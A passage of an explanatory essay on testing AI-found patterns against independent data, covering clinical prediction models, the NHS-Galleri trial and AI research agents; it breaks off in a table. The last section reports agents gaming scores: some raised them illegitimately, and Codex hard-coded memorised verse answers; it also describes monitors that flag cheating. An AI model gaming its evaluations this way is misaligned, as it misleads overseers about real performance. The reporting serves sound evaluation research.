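A simpler rule would suit the hospital better. The custodian says only "pass" or "fail", and closes the test set at the first pass. Dwork and colleagues prove that k yes-or-no answers can multiply the chance of a false pass by at most 2^k. Under this rule, every answer before a pass is "fail", so the team learns almost nothing it could exploit. The ordinary Bonferroni correction then works even if the team redesigns the pattern after every failure. To allow up to five attempts, the hospital would have to test each one at a significance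 level of 0.01 instead of 0.05.

### Models that failed in other trials and hospitals

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) compared several levels of held-out testing on the same problem. Their data covered 1,513 people with schizophrenia from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs. They trained models to predict whose symptoms would be in remission after four weeks, using 217 variables recorded at the start, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that a model predicts correctly, so chance is 50 per cent.

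| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Tests significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients as in training | 72% | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 60% | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 54% | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 54% | 2 of 5 |

The models averaged 54 per cent on other trials, which may reflect a faint real signal, so the paper's description of this as no better than chance is slightly too strong. The signal would still be far too weak to guide treatment. The patients differed between trials, with teenagers in one and older adults in another, but the models also did poorly between the most similar trials. Ordinary clinics differ more than these trials, which were carefully run and used the same symptom scale.

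Chekroud and colleagues point out that a model trained on one trial cannot learn the effect of anything that was the same for everyone in it, such as how the trial recruited patients. That is a reason to train on several trials, though doing so did not help in this case.

A model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had reached hundreds of US hospitals before outsiders tested it. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released the model in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites. In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, reports that the model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of patients.

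Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considers imprecise and not what matters to patients. The original model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so an alert based on the order gives the doctor little new information.

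*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the external tests of this model and several other Epic tools.

| Epic tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Readmission to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
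| Death, to plan end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration tool performed as well elsewhere as Epic had reported, so a large drop in performance is not inevitable. But average performance doesn't show how widely results differ between sites. In one study of nine hospitals, the sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

Epic has since released a second version, which each hospital system tunes on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, clearly better than the old version's 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. But each system had tuned the model locally, so the study is closer to four tests on later patients at the same site than to a test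 of one formula in four places. It shows that Epic's method of building a model works in several health systems.

To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the Michigan hospital would have needed to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so a shared cut-off would not have worked. Wong and colleagues chose those cut-offs using the test data, so a hospital that fixed one in advance might do worse. Even with the best local cut-off, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis. Likewise, the forty proteins could rank patients well at a second hospital while the registered cut-off gives far too many positives.

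### How rarely researchers use independent data

Many published models have never been tested in these ways. *Stool Studies Don't Pass the Sniff Test* (Quinn, 2021) reviewed 102 studies that used gut microbes to classify people. Of these, 21 set aside a test set, 14 of those 21 kept it out of the choice of measurements, and 11 of those 14 reported the score on it. One more study tested a classifier that others had already published. These 12 studies make up the 12 per cent that Lewandowski cites. Most of them tested on part of the original group of patients, which is the weakest kind of held-out test. Only 8 per cent of the 102 studies used a separately collected group.

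Studies that failed Quinn's check reported AUROCs that were between 0.02 and 0.11 higher, and larger studies tended to report lower AUROCs. Only one of the 102 studies reported a classifier no better than chance, which suggests that many failures were never published. Quinn was the only person who judged the studies, so another reader might have classified a few differently.

Some fields do this better, but still unevenly. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (2026) reviews 75 studies of patients with sepsis, 27 of which tested their models on data from an outside source. Several of those 27 trained on one public database and tested on another, most often using the pair MIMIC and eICU. If many teams use the same pair and publish only what works, the field is reusing one test set, even if each team looked at it only once.

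### When the system may already know the answer

Held-out data give no protection if the answer reached the system by another route, a problem called contamination. The case of José Penadés shows how hard this is to rule out. According to Google DeepMind, he described his research problem to Co-Scientist in 2024, and within two days it returned five ranked explanations. The first was his team's unpublished explanation that some superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species. Google's assurance that the system had not seen his work addresses only one route, a leak of his files.

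Co-Scientist could also have drawn on published papers, which already contained part of the answer. In 2023, Penadés's group published evidence that certain pieces of bacterial DNA spread by taking tails from viruses. The group had not yet published its finding that tails from different viruses let this DNA enter different species. Co-Scientist may therefore have only had to connect known findings, which is useful but a smaller achievement than working out the whole mechanism. Penadés also knew the answer when he wrote the question, and his wording could have narrowed the possibilities.

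Before running such a test, an overseer can break the expected answer into steps and search for each one in everything the system might have read. Someone who does not know the answer should write the question. The organisers of First Proof, a mathematics challenge held in February 2026, took the safest course and used ten unpublished research problems. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, solved six of them within the week allowed.

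Contamination could also affect the test of the forty proteins if a language model helped choose them and the hospital then tested them on a well-known public cohort, because the model's choice may already reflect published findings from that cohort, including any artifacts. The sample registration avoids this by using later patients.

### How to read a failed replication

If the forty proteins fail at a second hospital, the pattern may have been false, but the test may also have been too small. The probability that the pattern is real after a failed test is

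p(1 − power) / ( p(1 − power) + (1 − p)(1 − α) )

where p is the probability before the test and α is the threshold. Suppose p is 50 per cent and α is 0.05. A failure with a power of 0.8 lowers the probability to 17 per cent. With the power of 0.29 that results from planning around a doubled effect, a failure lowers it only to 43 per cent.

It also helps to look at the estimate, not just whether the pattern passed the test. Suppose the proteins had an AUROC of 0.82 on held-out patients at the first hospital and 0.66 at the second. If the second hospital tested 15 sick and 15 healthy people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its AUROC would run from about 0.46 to 0.86. That range includes both chance (0.5) and the original result, so the pattern could be absent at the second hospital or as strong as at the first. With 200 people in each group, the interval would run from about 0.61 to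 0.71. The pattern would then be present at the second hospital but weaker than at the first.

A real pattern can give a weaker result at a second hospital because the AUROC depends on which people the test has to tell apart. Very ill people are easy to distinguish from those who are barely ill. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the new sepsis model had its highest AUROC at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the median stay was about five hours, and its lowest in Michigan, where the median was nearly a day. The model may be equally good in both places but have had an easier task in Cleveland. To check for this, the second hospital can compare patients of similar age and severity at the two sites. It should also confirm that both hospitals define the disease in the same way and measure the proteins on the same scale.

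If a pattern fails a large, fair test at a second hospital, it may be an artifact of the first hospital, or it may hold only for people like the first hospital's patients. More data from the second hospital cannot distinguish these explanations. The first hospital can recruit new patients and remove the suspected source of the artifact, for instance by drawing everyone's blood at the same hour. If the pattern disappears, the blood-draw schedule probably produced it. If it persists, something about the patients may matter, such as their ancestry, their medicines or the stage of their disease.

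When a pattern fails in a second group of patients, researchers can nearly always find some difference between the groups to explain it, so they should be wary of stopping at that explanation. Depression researchers used such explanations for years to defend the serotonin gene's link to depression. If the hospital thinks its proteins work only in people at an early stage of the disease, it should register that claim and name a third hospital where the pattern should work and a fourth where it should fail.

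## Test the pattern on new cases and in experiments

An AI system cannot have read an outcome that has not happened yet. If the hospital locks its formula in January and applies it to people whose diagnoses come in June, the AI cannot have found those diagnoses in a paper, a database or a stray copy of a file. However, a record from January may already hint at the diagnosis, as an order for antibiotics does when a doctor suspects sepsis.

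New cases can also remove an artifact built into old samples. When the hospital collected its stored blood, the staff knew who was sick, so they could treat patients and volunteers differently. Suppose the hospital instead takes blood from 10,000 people without symptoms and waits to see who develops the disease. The staff can't single out the future patients for morning appointments, because nobody yet knows who they are. But this takes time, and it answers the slightly different question of who will get the disease, rather than who has it now.

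### Three designs

In a silent prediction, the model scores each new case, but nobody treating the patient sees the score. A custodian later compares the scores with what happened. In a laboratory experiment, researchers change something and watch the effect. In a randomised trial of a test, researchers randomly assign people to get the test or not, then compare the health of the two groups.

| Design | What the hospital would do with the forty proteins | Claim it can test |
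|---|---|---|
| Silent prediction | Score new patients, seal the scores, and compare them with later diagnoses | It predicts here, or elsewhere if other hospitals take part |
| Laboratory experiment | Raise or lower one of the proteins in cells or animals and watch for signs of the disease | It is causal, at least in those cells or animals |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide whose doctors receive the score, then compare the patients' health | Acting on it helps |

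### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting is close to ideal for silent prediction. Hurricane forecasters cannot read an AI model's reasoning, but they can see where each storm goes. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. It ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools, AFP (2026) reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Michael Lowry (2026) compared its forecasts with the center's official ones for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted the storms' paths better than the official forecasts did, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

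Several things make this record convincing. The center updates its forecast every six hours while a storm is active, so predictions accumulate quickly. Within five days everyone knows where the storm went, and the error is a distance on a map, which leaves little to argue about. Rival forecasts cover the same storms, so an unusually difficult season does not favour any one of them. People's responses to a forecast also do not change the storm's path.

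A model's storm forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because two forecasts of the same storm made six hours apart share most of the same weather and tend to go wrong together. A season with a dozen storms is therefore closer to a dozen tests than to several hundred. A good average is also weak evidence of how the model will handle kinds of storm that have hardly occurred since it came into use, which is one reason to keep people in charge of the official forecast.

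### Laboratory tests of AI hypotheses

Researchers can produce outcomes in a laboratory instead of waiting for them. Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules to predict which ones would stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They then used it to rank a library of existing drugs and experimental compounds. Of the 99 highly ranked molecules they tested, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with only 2 of the 63 molecules with the lowest scores.

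The low-ranked molecules matter as much as the high-ranked ones, because without them, 51 successes out of 99 could have meant that molecules in the library often kill *E. coli* at the dose used, whatever their rank. Since the researchers added the molecules themselves, the experiment also tested whether the molecules caused the effect, as well as whether the predictions were right. One of the successful molecules, which they named halicin, later cleared infections in mice.

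The liver-fibrosis test of Co-Scientist was far smaller and, at least in Google DeepMind's account, had no such comparison. Two of the three drugs Co-Scientist picked worked in human liver cells, and neither of the two Gary Peltz picked did. If exactly two of the five drugs work, the chance that both would be among Co-Scientist's three by luck is 3 in 10. If two-thirds of Co-Scientist's picks really work and one-third of an expert's do, an experiment would need just over 30 drugs from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also include some drugs chosen at random, to show how easy the test is to pass.

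The result is better evidence about the two drugs than about the system that picked them. The drugs reduced scarring in living human cells, but those cells were in a dish. A patient also has a blood supply, other organs that a drug could harm, and scarring that may have built up over twenty years.

Google DeepMind has built a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays independent scientists to test hypotheses that its agents helped to produce. An overseer could learn a lot from these tests if the scientists registered every hypothesis before testing it and published the failures too.

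Tests in patients take much longer. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier randomised trial in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest daily dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the results did little more than justify a larger trial.

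The first patient in the larger trial received the drug on 9 September 2026, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. A faster AI system would not shorten that wait by much, because researchers still have to recruit patients and see whether their lungs deteriorate.

### What the Galleri test detects

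The NHS-Galleri trial is a randomised trial, in a national health service, of a machine-learned pattern first tested on stored samples. Few other machine-learned patterns have got this far. Cancer changes the methyl groups on the DNA that dying cells release into the blood. According to *Current Challenges of Methylation-Based Liquid Biopsies in Cancer Diagnostics*, Grail's test reads more than a million sites where a methyl group can attach, across more than 100,000 regions of the genome. A machine-learning program uses these readings to detect whether there is a cancer signal and estimate which organ it comes from.

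Sasieni, Swanton and Neal (2025), in *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial*, describe the evidence that persuaded them to run the trial. By 2020 Grail had finalised the test and tried it on people whose cancer status was already known. It flagged 51.5 per cent of the cancers and only 0.5 per cent of the people without cancer. The share of cancers it caught rose from 17 per cent at stage I, when a tumour is small and confined to one place, to 90 per cent at stage IV, when it has spread to distant organs.

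A study called PATHFINDER then tried the original version of the test on people without symptoms. The test led to the diagnosis of 36 cancers, but another 86 appeared within a year in people who had tested negative, so it caught 29.5 per cent of these cancers. Much of the drop from 51.5 per cent was probably because the earlier patients already had a diagnosis, and such patients tend to have larger tumours, which release more DNA.

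### The trial and its main result

PATHFINDER could show that the test found cancers, but without a comparison group it could not show whether finding them helped patients. To find out, the NHS-Galleri team invited about 1.5 million people aged 50 to 77 in England to join a trial. Everyone who joined gave blood, and the team then randomly assigned each person's sample to be tested or stored. Only people with a positive result learned which group they were in, so the rest had no reason to change their behaviour.

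The pattern again predicted cancer in a different country and health system from PATHFINDER's. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,801 positive results from 197,146 tests over the three rounds. Doctors found cancer after 937 of the positive results, or 52 per cent, compared with about 1.1 per cent of the negative results. A cancer diagnosis in the following year was therefore about 48 times as likely after a positive result. The test caught 30.7 per cent of all cancers, close to the PATHFINDER figure, and about half or more of cancers of the 12 deadly types that the trial had singled out in advance.

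Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, report that testing did not reduce the trial's main outcome, the number of people diagnosed with one of those 12 types at stage III or IV.

| Diagnoses of the 12 types | Blood tested | Blood stored | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage III or IV | 706 | 688 | 1.03 (0.92 to 1.14) |
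| Stage IV | 342 | 397 | 0.86 (0.74 to 1.00) |
| Stage III | 360 | 287 | about 1.25 (1.07 to 1.46) |
| Stage I or II | 647 | 559 | 1.16 (1.03 to 1.30) |

The team did not publish a ratio for stage III. The one in the table comes from a standard approximation for two groups of equal size with a and b diagnoses:

95% interval ≈ (a/b) × exp( ± 1.96 √(1/a + 1/b) )

For stages III and IV together this gives 0.92 to 1.14, which matches the published interval. The formula contains the number of diagnoses but not the number of participants, which explains why the trial had to be so large. Among more than 142,000 participants, only 1,394 diagnoses counted towards the main result.

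The failure was informative because the team's simulations had projected a reduction of about 20 per cent, and the interval excludes any reduction of more than about 8 per cent over the period of the trial. The pattern is real, but using it did not achieve the trial's aim in the time allowed. One likely reason is that the test detects large tumours much more easily than small ones, and some of the cancers it found had already reached stage III.

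### The dispute over stage IV

Grail and its critics disagree about the second row of the table. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) gives a stage IV interval of 0.744 to 0.998 and calls the result nominally significant. That interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.045. Stage IV diagnoses were 9 per cent lower in the first round, 22 per cent in the second and 26 per cent in the third.

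Under the trial's rules, the team could not claim this as a finding. To limit false positives, they had planned a fixed sequence of tests that would stop at the first failure, and the first test failed. Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from GRAIL*, says that secondary results of this kind can suggest hypotheses but cannot prove a benefit. The trial's registry entry lists 17 secondary outcomes. Some, such as anxiety, have nothing to do with cancer stage, but a p-value of 0.045 is still weak evidence when several outcomes could have produced one that low by chance.

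The trial's results improved steadily from round to round, but the improvement is too small to rule out chance. The ratio was 0.91 in the first round (interval 0.71 to 1.18) and 0.74 in the third (interval 0.57 to 0.95). Even if the true effect were the same in both rounds, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The oncologist Gilberto Lopes calls the trial negative by its own standard, but he goes further than the data justify when he considers the improvement a sign of a real effect and not noise.

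The rise in stage III diagnoses is harder to explain. Harpal Kumar of Grail argues that screening caught some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV, and caught others that are still undiagnosed in the comparison group. In the count that separates the two stages, stage IV diagnoses fell by 53 and stage III diagnoses rose by 73. Cancers caught before they reached stage IV can therefore account for at most 53 of the extra stage III diagnoses. The remaining 20 could be cancers found early, but a difference that small could also easily be chance.

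Another possibility is overdiagnosis, which means detecting cancers that would never have caused trouble. Cobb (2026) reports in *GRAIL presses on with Galleri test despite missed primary endpoint* that screening experts see signs of it in the subgroups where Grail sees benefit. Overall, doctors diagnosed cancer in 3,637 people in the tested group and 3,400 in the control group. But Sasieni and colleagues found 21 per cent fewer diagnoses after an emergency hospital visit in the tested group, 225 compared with 286. Lopes points out that overdiagnosis cannot easily explain that fall, because harmless cancers rarely cause emergencies.

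More time should help separate these explanations. If screening only found cancers early, the comparison group will catch up as its hidden cancers cause symptoms, whereas overdiagnosed cancers will never appear there. According to the trial's website, NHS-Galleri, the researchers have decided to look at cancer stage again with another 12 months of data. They decided this after seeing the first result, so the new analysis tests a new hypothesis. It will be more convincing if they state beforehand how much catching up Kumar's explanation requires.

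### Checking the record

The trial's registry entry shows why exact wording matters. Until 13 April 2026, the main outcome in ISRCTN's *Does screening with the Galleri test in the NHS reduce the likelihood* (2021) was only the "incidence and stage at diagnosis" of cancers that doctors can stage. The entry changed that day, after the missed goal had become public, to name stages III and IV, the 12 cancer types and the sequence of tests. According to a note, the protocol had not changed and the new wording clarifies it. *Cell-Free DNA–Based Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2022), which describes the trial's design, had already given fewer late-stage cancers as the aim, and the team did report a failure on that measure. But someone with only the old entry could not have told whether fewer stage IV cancers would count as success.

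Accounts of the trial also give different numbers of participants. Sasieni and colleagues report that 142,826 people consented and that 142,250 gave blood and entered the two groups, which makes 142,250 the right figure for comparing the groups. The registry gives 142,318, and ecancer's *ASCO 2026* (2026), which reproduces a summary from the American Society of Clinical Oncology, gives 142,924. Neither explains the difference. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* gives 142,942, probably the same number as ecancer's with two digits swapped. The largest gap is less than half a per cent and could not change the result.

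Regulators may ask a narrower question than the trial did. In September 2026 an advisory panel to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered whether to recommend approval. Mogensen, in *Blood test for multiple cancers clears crucial hurdle*, reports that the ten members agreed unanimously that the test is safe, but split six to four on whether it is effective. Seven thought its benefits outweigh its risks, two disagreed and one abstained. One member changed sides twice, according to McGill's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?*

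The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026) reports that the panel wanted Grail to drop the word "early" from its claims, and that the FDA said it would not consider clinical benefit in its decision. If so, approval would mean that the test detects cancer safely, but it would not show whether people who take the test live longer.

### Slow outcomes, substitutes and harm

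Even a clear fall in late-stage cancer would not have shown that screening saves lives. The team used it as a surrogate endpoint, an outcome measured in place of the one people care about because it arrives sooner. They had good reason not to wait for data on deaths. In their 2025 account of the design, Sasieni and colleagues list five cancer screening trials that each took at least 15 years to publish their effect on deaths, and another that took nine. By then treatments have changed, and the test may be obsolete. They note that failed trials of chest X-rays provide no evidence about the newer scans that doctors now use to look for lung cancer.

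They also cite analyses in which screening trials with larger falls in advanced cancer tended to have larger falls in deaths. But this pattern may not hold for a new test. In a British trial of about 200,000 women, Menon and colleagues (2021) found that yearly screening with a blood test, followed by scans where needed, reduced stage IV ovarian cancer by about a quarter but did not significantly reduce deaths from the disease. The tumours that screening caught earlier may have been incurable at either stage. This is a strong reason for caution about Galleri's stage IV result, which is smaller and less certain. The NHS-Galleri team will also report deaths, but did not design the trial to be large enough to detect a difference in them.

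Tests can also do harm, and almost any screening test will look safe to an overseer who counts only the harms of the test itself and not those of the follow-up. In the trial, 864 positive results led to investigations that found no cancer. Before the results were known, Sasieni and colleagues estimated that screening everyone aged 50 to 77 in England every year would produce about 100,000 false alarms a year. Almost nobody had a bad reaction to the blood test, but the trial did not systematically record complications after patients went to hospital for scans or biopsies.

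Silent prediction avoids most of these harms, but it creates an ethical problem. If the hospital's model marks someone as very likely to have a treatable disease, that person could die because the score was kept secret. The NHS-Galleri team avoided this problem by leaving the comparison group's blood untested, so there were no results to withhold. The hospital could similarly freeze samples and score them once the outcomes are known, provided that it has locked the formula first.

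### Predictions that alter what they predict

People with a positive Galleri result go for scans, which find cancers that would otherwise have stayed hidden for years. Part of the test's 52 per cent success rate may therefore come from the extra searching. To check this, the team plans to test the first stored blood samples from people in the comparison group who were later diagnosed with cancer, and count how many would have been positive. No Galleri result influenced these people's care, so comparing them with the tested group should show how many diagnoses the test itself brought about.

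*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative when they change the outcomes they predict. Many medical predictions are performative because doctors act on them. If a model warns of sepsis and a nurse starts treatment in time, the patient recovers and the warning looks like a false alarm. Acting on predictions can therefore make a useful model seem inaccurate or a harmful one seem accurate.

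Suppose a hospital treats 200 people with a certain cancer, 100 with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. Within two years, 60 of those with fast-growing tumours die, as do 30 of those with slow-growing ones. A model trained on these results labels fast-growing tumours high-risk. Doctors then decide not to give high-risk patients the treatment, because it is gruelling and seems unlikely to save them. But fast-growing tumours respond well to the treatment, and without it 90 of every 100 such patients would die within two years.

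| | Everyone treated | High-risk patients untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 people with fast-growing tumours | 60 | 90 |
| Deaths among 100 people with slow-growing tumours | 30 | 30 |
| AUROC of the model, with ties counted as half | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Thirty more people die, and the model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.81. A silent test before the hospital adopted the model would not have revealed the danger, because the model was accurate then too.

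The one warning in the figures is that 90 per cent of the high-risk group died, when the model had predicted 60 per cent. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's predicted risks match the real ones both before and after doctors start using it, the model has not changed outcomes and so was useless for their decisions. A mismatch therefore shows that something changed, but not whether the model caused the change or whether patients are better off.

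Updating the model removes even that warning. Trained on the new patients, it predicts that 90 per cent of the high-risk group will die, doctors go on withholding treatment, and 90 per cent die. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if

ε < γ/β

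where ε measures how strongly the outcomes respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the prediction error curves upwards around its minimum, and β how abruptly the slope of that error can change. The theorem concerns only the accuracy of the predictions. In the example, it is easier to predict deaths when 90 per cent of a group die than when 60 per cent do, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would prefer the hospital that withholds treatment.

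A randomised trial would expose the harm. If doctors saw the score for randomly chosen patients, about 60 per cent of those patients would die, compared with 45 per cent of the others. With about 170 patients in each group, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Doctors who see some scores may start to guess the rest, so randomising whole hospitals would be safer, though this usually requires more patients.

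## Checking what AI research agents find about AI models

When an AI agent reports that a training method makes models more honest, researchers can test the claim by training another model, which takes an hour or two. Testing whether the forty proteins predict disease takes much longer, because researchers have to wait for people to fall ill. But hospitals usually find out eventually who had the disease, and nobody has an equally good way to find out whether a model is honest.

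### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents do research of this kind. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of how to train a capable model when the only available teacher is less capable. This is a small-scale version of scalable oversight, with the weak teacher standing in for people.

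The teacher was a small language model that judged which of two chatbot replies was better, and it made many mistakes. The student, a model about eight times larger, learned from those judgements. The team measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it learns from correct answers instead. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a student that is right 70 per cent of the time has a PGR of 0.5.

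Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked for five days. The agents started from different vague suggestions, such as reweighting the training data, and shared their findings and code. Their best method reached 0.97, so the student did almost as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The whole search cost about $18,000.

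The agents had an advantage over the researchers because they could invent new methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones. The agents also worked a total of 800 hours, and two people working around the clock for seven days would total only 336.

### Trials on other tasks and a larger model

The team then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and computer code, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust the settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relied heavily on the answers the student gave before any training, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics.

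The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, using Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. The two accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. That method estimates how likely each of the teacher's judgements is to be wrong and corrects the doubtful ones before training. Wen and colleagues' account is more detailed and probably right, so the trial probably did not test the method that reached 0.97. They also suspect they set up the trial badly, because the way they asked the model for its own opinion gave too weak a signal.

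### How the test set became a tuning set

The agents never had the correct answers to the test questions. They could send predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR score each time. They used each score to decide what to try next, so the scores became a less reliable measure of performance on new data, as happens with any reused test set. Wen and colleagues say the test set was essentially a validation set, meaning data used to tune a method. Limiting the number of scores helped only once the limit was down to about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Some agents also raised their scores in illegitimate ways that none of the researchers had predicted, and the team disqualified those results.

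Part of the test data was "out of distribution", meaning that it came from other sources or was harder than the training data. A trick that depends on a quirk of one dataset should fail there. But some of these tricks also worked on the out-of-distribution data for mathematics and code. Both sets of data presumably had the same quirks, just as a second hospital might also draw its patients' blood in the morning.

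The team had run its main search on chat data because that data was harder to exploit. The scores of 0.94 and 0.47 are stronger evidence than the 0.97 because a method developed on chat data is unlikely to depend on quirks of the mathematics or code datasets.

### Memorised answers

Even a simple held-out set can change the conclusions a great deal. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to write a program that uses an imperfect automatic transcript to identify which verses of the Quran someone has recited. Each agent did this three times, changing the program and keeping any change that lowered its error score.

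Codex's average error was 0.007, about a tenth of Claude Code's 0.078. But Codex's programs had between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into them, and much of its lead came from memorising the answers for particular recordings. It could do this because the score report printed the right answer whenever the program got one wrong.

The researchers then registered their predictions and ran the comparison again. They held out 107 of the 258 recordings and told the agents they had done so, stopped printing the right answers, and isolated the runs from one another. This time Codex's programs contained no memorised verse numbers. On the held-out recordings, Codex's error was 0.085 and Claude Code's was 0.121.

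The researchers had expected Codex's work to transfer badly, but it transferred well. Memorised answers had exaggerated Codex's lead, but the rest of its program was good. Three runs per agent are too few to rank the two. One Codex program also misclassified a recording of something else as a recitation, and that error alone put Claude Code ahead on the full score.

### A follow-up with more safeguards

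*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) followed up on the April study. It covered ten alignment failures, which are ways a model can behave badly even though it is able to behave well. They included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) and prompt injection (obeying instructions that someone has hidden in a text the model is processing). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small model. Most of the new safeguards address a weakness of the April study.

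| Weakness in April | Safeguard in August | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An agent could describe its method after seeing the score | The agent wrote a short methods paper, which nobody could change once training began | The paper fixes the method but sets no pass mark |
| Agents tuned their methods on the test set | Each failure had a hidden benchmark that the agents never saw | The researchers used it to choose which method to audit |
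| A method could depend on quirks of one dataset | Agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once | The benchmarks may share a flaw |
| Some tricks passed the out-of-distribution test | Separate audits used newly invented conversations | Claude models ran and graded the audits of methods that Claude agents had found |
| A method gave no clear gain on a larger model | The researchers tried the methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | Those models were still small |
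| Some agents raised scores illegitimately | One monitor read each program before it ran, and another checked the records afterwards | A monitor can miss things |

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

They combined the shares using a geometric mean. A method that closed 80, 80 and 10 per cent of three gaps would score 40 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for an ordinary average, and a method that left any benchmark at its old level would score zero. Such uneven results occurred when the agents had to improve only one benchmark for prompt injection. Their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 per cent on another, and it made a third worse.

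With all the safeguards in place, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further tests also beat that model in almost all the audits, and the gains held on the larger models. The later monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent) as attempts to cheat, and none of these was among the methods the researchers reported.

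The researchers also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The people had up to eight hours to write down a method but could not test and improve it. The agents' best method scored higher on all seven failures that the people had chosen. Chen and colleagues caution that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, another example of the winner's curse. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while six human proposals closed 20 per cent on average. This compares the agents' best method with a typical human one. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

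### What the audits and ability checks found

The audits are the best evidence in the study because nobody used them to choose the methods. Chen and colleagues ran them with Petri, a program in which one language model invents conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour from the model being tested. Another language model grades the worst thing the tested model does, from 1 (safe) to 10. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower in the agents' ranking.

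| Method | Audit score for deception | Audit score for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
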